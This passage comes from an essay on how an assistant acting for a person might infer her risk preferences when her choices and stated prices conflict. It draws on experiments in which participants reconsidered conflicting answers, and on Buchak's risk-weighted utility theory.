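Defenders have replied that they don't need this agent. According to *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), Hausman regards a purified preference as an account of what matters most to a person, one that the person can accept or dispute. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases another defence on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's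 attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons.

But requiring attitudes to be consistent doesn't determine which one to change, because the woman could change either her choices or her price. Economists who try to infer what people want from choices that contain systematic errors, as Beshears and colleagues did in 2008, therefore need evidence about the errors. For example, if we knew she had misread the price question, we would have a good reason to follow her choices.

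### Following only the answers that agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. As Infante and colleagues explain, they separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect what someone picks but have no bearing on how good the options are. The rule ranks one option above another only if changing these conditions doesn't change which one the person prefers. If we treat the question format as an ancillary condition, we get these results for the woman:

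| Sure amount offered instead of the gamble | Her choices favour | Her price favours | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | the gamble | the gamble | gamble is better |
| $30 | $30 | the gamble | none |
| $35 | $35 | the gamble | none |
| $40 | $40 | the gamble | none |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 is better |

This rule never overrules a preference she expresses in both formats, and it requires no theory of her mistakes. But it gives the assistant no guidance about the $35.

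The assistant also can't treat unranked options as equally good. If it holds a sure $40 for her, it may swap that for the gamble, since the rule ranks neither above the other, and then swap the gamble for a sure $30 for the same reason. She would then have lost $10, although the rule permitted both swaps. To avoid this, the assistant would have to keep a record of what it had already given up.

The rule leaves more unranked in some decisions than in others. If a person's answers varied as much as the averages from Holzmeister and Stefan's four methods, the rule wouldn't rank a coin toss for $100 or nothing against sure amounts within a range about $31 wide. For a coin toss for €15 or €5, that range would be only about €0.60 wide.

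Bernheim and Rangel suggest shrinking the gap by discarding "suspect" choices, which people make when something impairs their ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their decisions. The assistant should take the $35 if we discard the woman's price, and the gamble if we discard her choices.

One could argue for discarding either answer, because she may give too much weight to the $100 prize when she sets a price, and too much to the attribute she considers most important when she chooses. To decide between the two, we would need to know how much weight the prize deserves, which we can't learn from psychology.

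### Letting people reconsider

The woman could decide for herself which answer to discard. Benjamin and colleagues tested this idea with 596 Cornell University students, who made imaginary retirement investments. The outcomes were amounts of money to spend each year from age 65. Students faced the same decisions in several versions. One version showed a risky plan as a gamble that could lead to a second gamble, and another showed it as a single gamble with the combined odds. Students answered these two versions differently 26% of the time.

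The researchers then showed each student pairs of her own conflicting answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. She could change either answer, change both or keep both. The researchers also showed her some pairs that already agreed. Two to four weeks later, 237 students repeated the whole procedure, and the results below are for them.

| Share of possible conflicts that occurred | First answers | After both sessions |
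|---|---|---|
| Different answers to two versions of a decision | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) | 38.1% | 5.3% |

Students who saw two conflicting answers made them consistent 46% of the time, but they changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. So they weren't just changing answers whenever someone asked.

Reconsideration did not reduce one kind of conflict. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and the rate was about 14% both before and after they reconsidered. For these students, having given up the safe investment may be a real reason to choose differently.

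On average, students who revised their answers moved towards the riskier option, but they may not have become more willing to take risks. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model that separates r from random error and found no clear change in average r, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. The estimated r was typically about 0.67 at the start, low enough for most students to prefer the riskier option in nearly every question. Errors therefore tended to make them look too cautious, and less so as the errors shrank. If this is right, a model that copied their first answers would have taken less risk than they wanted.

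Benjamin and colleagues looked for one particular format that students revised their answers towards, but did not find one. Developers could have used such a format from the start. The researchers had expected students to move towards their answers to the simpler versions, but found no sign of this.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), participants said which rules they wanted to follow before they saw any conflicts. One rule was that someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. Participants could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves, with real money at stake. They accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 10% of the time.

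Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants the cases in which their choices broke a rule they had accepted. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and kept both the rule and the conflicting choices in just over a third.

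People were less willing to revise their choices to fit independence, the rule that Allais's choices break. Independence requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when we mix each with the same third gamble. Benjamin and colleagues report that people who had accepted this rule revised their choices to fit it only 34% of the time. A developer who treated every departure from expected utility theory as a mistake would therefore often correct choices that people had decided to keep.

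### Is reconsidering one more format?

If reconsidering reveals what people really want, small changes in how researchers organise it should not matter much. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure and got a very different result. They removed the opposite rules, which may have made the standard ones look more attractive by comparison. They also let people revise all the choices related to a rule together, and displayed the lotteries so that people could compare what each would pay on the same draw. This is one of their examples:

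| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 dominates Lottery 2. Both have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for Lottery 2. However, someone who picks Lottery 1 may end up in the last column and get nothing, knowing that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to pick Lottery 2.

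With these changes, acceptance of the rules ranged from about 40% to above 80%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later accepted the rule and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she rejected the rule and kept her choices. Of the violations they could classify, nearly 70% were intentional. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for every rule except the one against picking dominated lotteries.

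The 47% and the remaining 30% or so are shares of different groups, so we can't compare them directly. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, while Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never accepted the rule. This difference explains part of the contrast, but people still seem more likely to stand by a choice when the display shows them a reason for it than when it shows only a general rule.

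Benjamin and colleagues also note that their procedure may have pushed students towards consistency. Students read in the instructions that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in the second, wording that hints at an error. Matching options were also labelled with the same letter in both versions.

Asking a person to reconsider her conflicting answers is another way of eliciting her preferences, and it also affects what she says. But it lets her see both answers and say which one she stands by. Her revised answer is therefore a better guide for the assistant than either of the first two, provided that the assistant presents the reasons for both equally well.

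It is less clear how long such an answer lasts. Students' consistency improved far more within each session than between the two. Agreement between sessions was 68% for their first answers and 72% for their final answers, and it should have risen much more if students had been uncovering a stable preference. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, so some of their answers could reasonably differ. But among those who faced the same sums, agreement still rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%.

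Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had changed an answer. In 46% of the responses, students said their first choice was a mistake, and in 38% they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers take both as support for consistency, but the second response could equally mean that the procedure created a new preference.

No one in these experiments was asked to reconcile a choice with a price, so we can't tell from the results which value the woman would keep.

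### Is risk aversion an attitude to respect or an error to correct?

Suppose she reconsiders and decides the gamble is worth only $25 to her. Its expected value is $50, so an adviser might wonder whether to talk her out of her caution.

If her reason is that a second $50 would do less for her than the first, nobody needs to correct her. Expected utility theory allows this, and r measures it. The dispute is about people who are still cautious after we count everything an outcome is worth to them. Say that Kate, who dislikes the risk of not getting a table, values dinner at the fashionable restaurant at 10, dinner at the mediocre one at 4 and no dinner at 0. If she has a 50% chance of a table at the fashionable restaurant, trying it has an expected utility of 5, so under the theory she should choose it over the mediocre one, but she books the mediocre one.

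Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that she is being irrational. One is that expected utility theory follows from rules that any rational person should accept. The other is that people who follow it do better in the long run.

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects this conclusion in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person has to settle three things: how much she values each outcome, how likely each one is, and how much the chance of something better should count against the guarantee of avoiding something worse. Expected utility theory leaves no room for the third. For a gamble with two outcomes, her rule is

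value = u(worse) + w(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the probability of the better outcome and w(p) is the weight that the person gives it. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. If Kate's weight is p², a 50% chance counts for 0.25, so trying the fashionable restaurant is worth 2.5 to her and she is right to book the other one.

The same weights can explain Allais's choices. Suppose someone values $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2. A gamble with a 99% chance of at least $1 million, including a 10% chance of $5 million, is then worth 0.99² + 0.1², or 0.990, so she prefers a certain $1 million. She also prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, worth 2 × 0.1², or 0.020, to an 11% chance of $1 million, worth 0.11², or 0.012.

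Prospect theory uses similar weights to describe what people do, and the doctor's method treats them as errors and removes them. On Buchak's view, the weights can be part of what a person wants. Kate knows that her chance is 50%, so she isn't wrong about the odds. Averages describe many tries, but she will have only one dinner tonight, and it is up to her how much a bad evening should count. Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite the economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross (2017), who hold that assessments of welfare should recognise that people are not expected utility maximisers. If that is right, a model should remove random error from Kate's answers but keep her weights.

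The long-run argument is still a reason to take risks when decisions repeat. If Kate tries the fashionable restaurant on 100 independent occasions and the values add up, she can expect a total of about 500, compared with 400 from always booking. Her chance of getting less than 400 is under 2%. Even with her cautious weights, the 100 attempts together are worth about 472 to her. So although her caution about any single dinner is reasonable, judging each dinner separately would be a mistake by her own standards. An agent that makes many small decisions for her could respect her risk attitude by applying it to all of them together. The argument gives the agent much less reason to take risks with a rare decision, such as choosing a pension.

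An adviser and a proxy should also handle the disagreement differently. An adviser who thinks Kate is too cautious can show her these figures and let her decide. Hausman and Welch (2010), whom Infante and colleagues discuss, think such rational persuasion leaves a person in control of her own decisions, unlike tactics that exploit flaws in her decision-making. A proxy that acts without asking can't persuade her. If it replaces her weights with the real probabilities, it takes risks she has refused, based on a philosophical theory she may reject. The proxy has better grounds for correcting a factual error, such as a belief that the restaurant is always full.

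### When there was no preference to find

Some psychological evidence suggests that people construct their preferences when asked about them. If so, the woman may have had no value for the gamble until she answered. In that case, neither answer would misreport her preferences, and a model would have no error to remove.

A model can still predict her answers correctly. "She will take the $35 if we offer her the choice" and "she will price the gamble above $35" can both be true, and we can check each by asking her. But "she prefers the $35" would be neither true nor false unless we specified the format. A developer could therefore report that a model predicts 90% of people's choices, but not that it identifies what they want 90% of the time. The model could also predict how often she would give each answer across many formats, but even a perfect forecast would not determine what the assistant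 should do.

Her answers still rule out some choices. She prefers a sure $50 to the gamble in both formats, so an assistant that took the gamble would contradict her answers in both. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI training data. They recommend excluding or giving less weight to answers that reflect no preference, and using constructed preferences with caution because they contain a weak signal.

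To decide whether the assistant should take the $35, its developers would need a procedure they can justify without claiming to have found her true preference. They could set a default, such as following her answers in the format that most resembles the decision. Here the assistant faces a choice, so it would follow her choices and take the $35. Infante and colleagues give this default some support by suggesting that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. But the default fails when several formats resemble the decision equally well.

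The woman could instead agree to a rule before she knows which option it favours. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did something like this when they let their choices be determined by rules. But many later kept choices that broke those rules, so her agreement should not bind her permanently.

The assistant could also ask for fresh consent by telling her that her choices favor the $35 but her price favors the gamble, explaining what she could gain or lose, and letting her decide. Her answer would be another constructed preference, but she would give it knowing that her earlier answers conflicted. Asking takes time, so it is more suitable for a pension decision than for a restaurant booking.

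With any of these procedures, whoever designs the questions can influence the answers. Suppose a broker earns a commission on risky products and knows that customers favour gambles with large prizes when asked to put a price on each gamble. The broker could ask every customer for prices in this way and then claim to be following their preferences. A fair procedure would at least require developers to choose the question format before they know which answer benefits them, and to tell users about the alternatives.

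The unconscious patient can't give fresh consent, so the doctor has to work with his inconsistent survey answers. Infante and colleagues think she may reasonably adjust them to fit expected utility theory if she needs consistent figures to make a decision. They compare this to an economist who has to assign one home address to a person who has two. The doctor can defend the treatment she chooses as a sensible use of the patient's answers, but she can't claim to have discovered what he really wanted.
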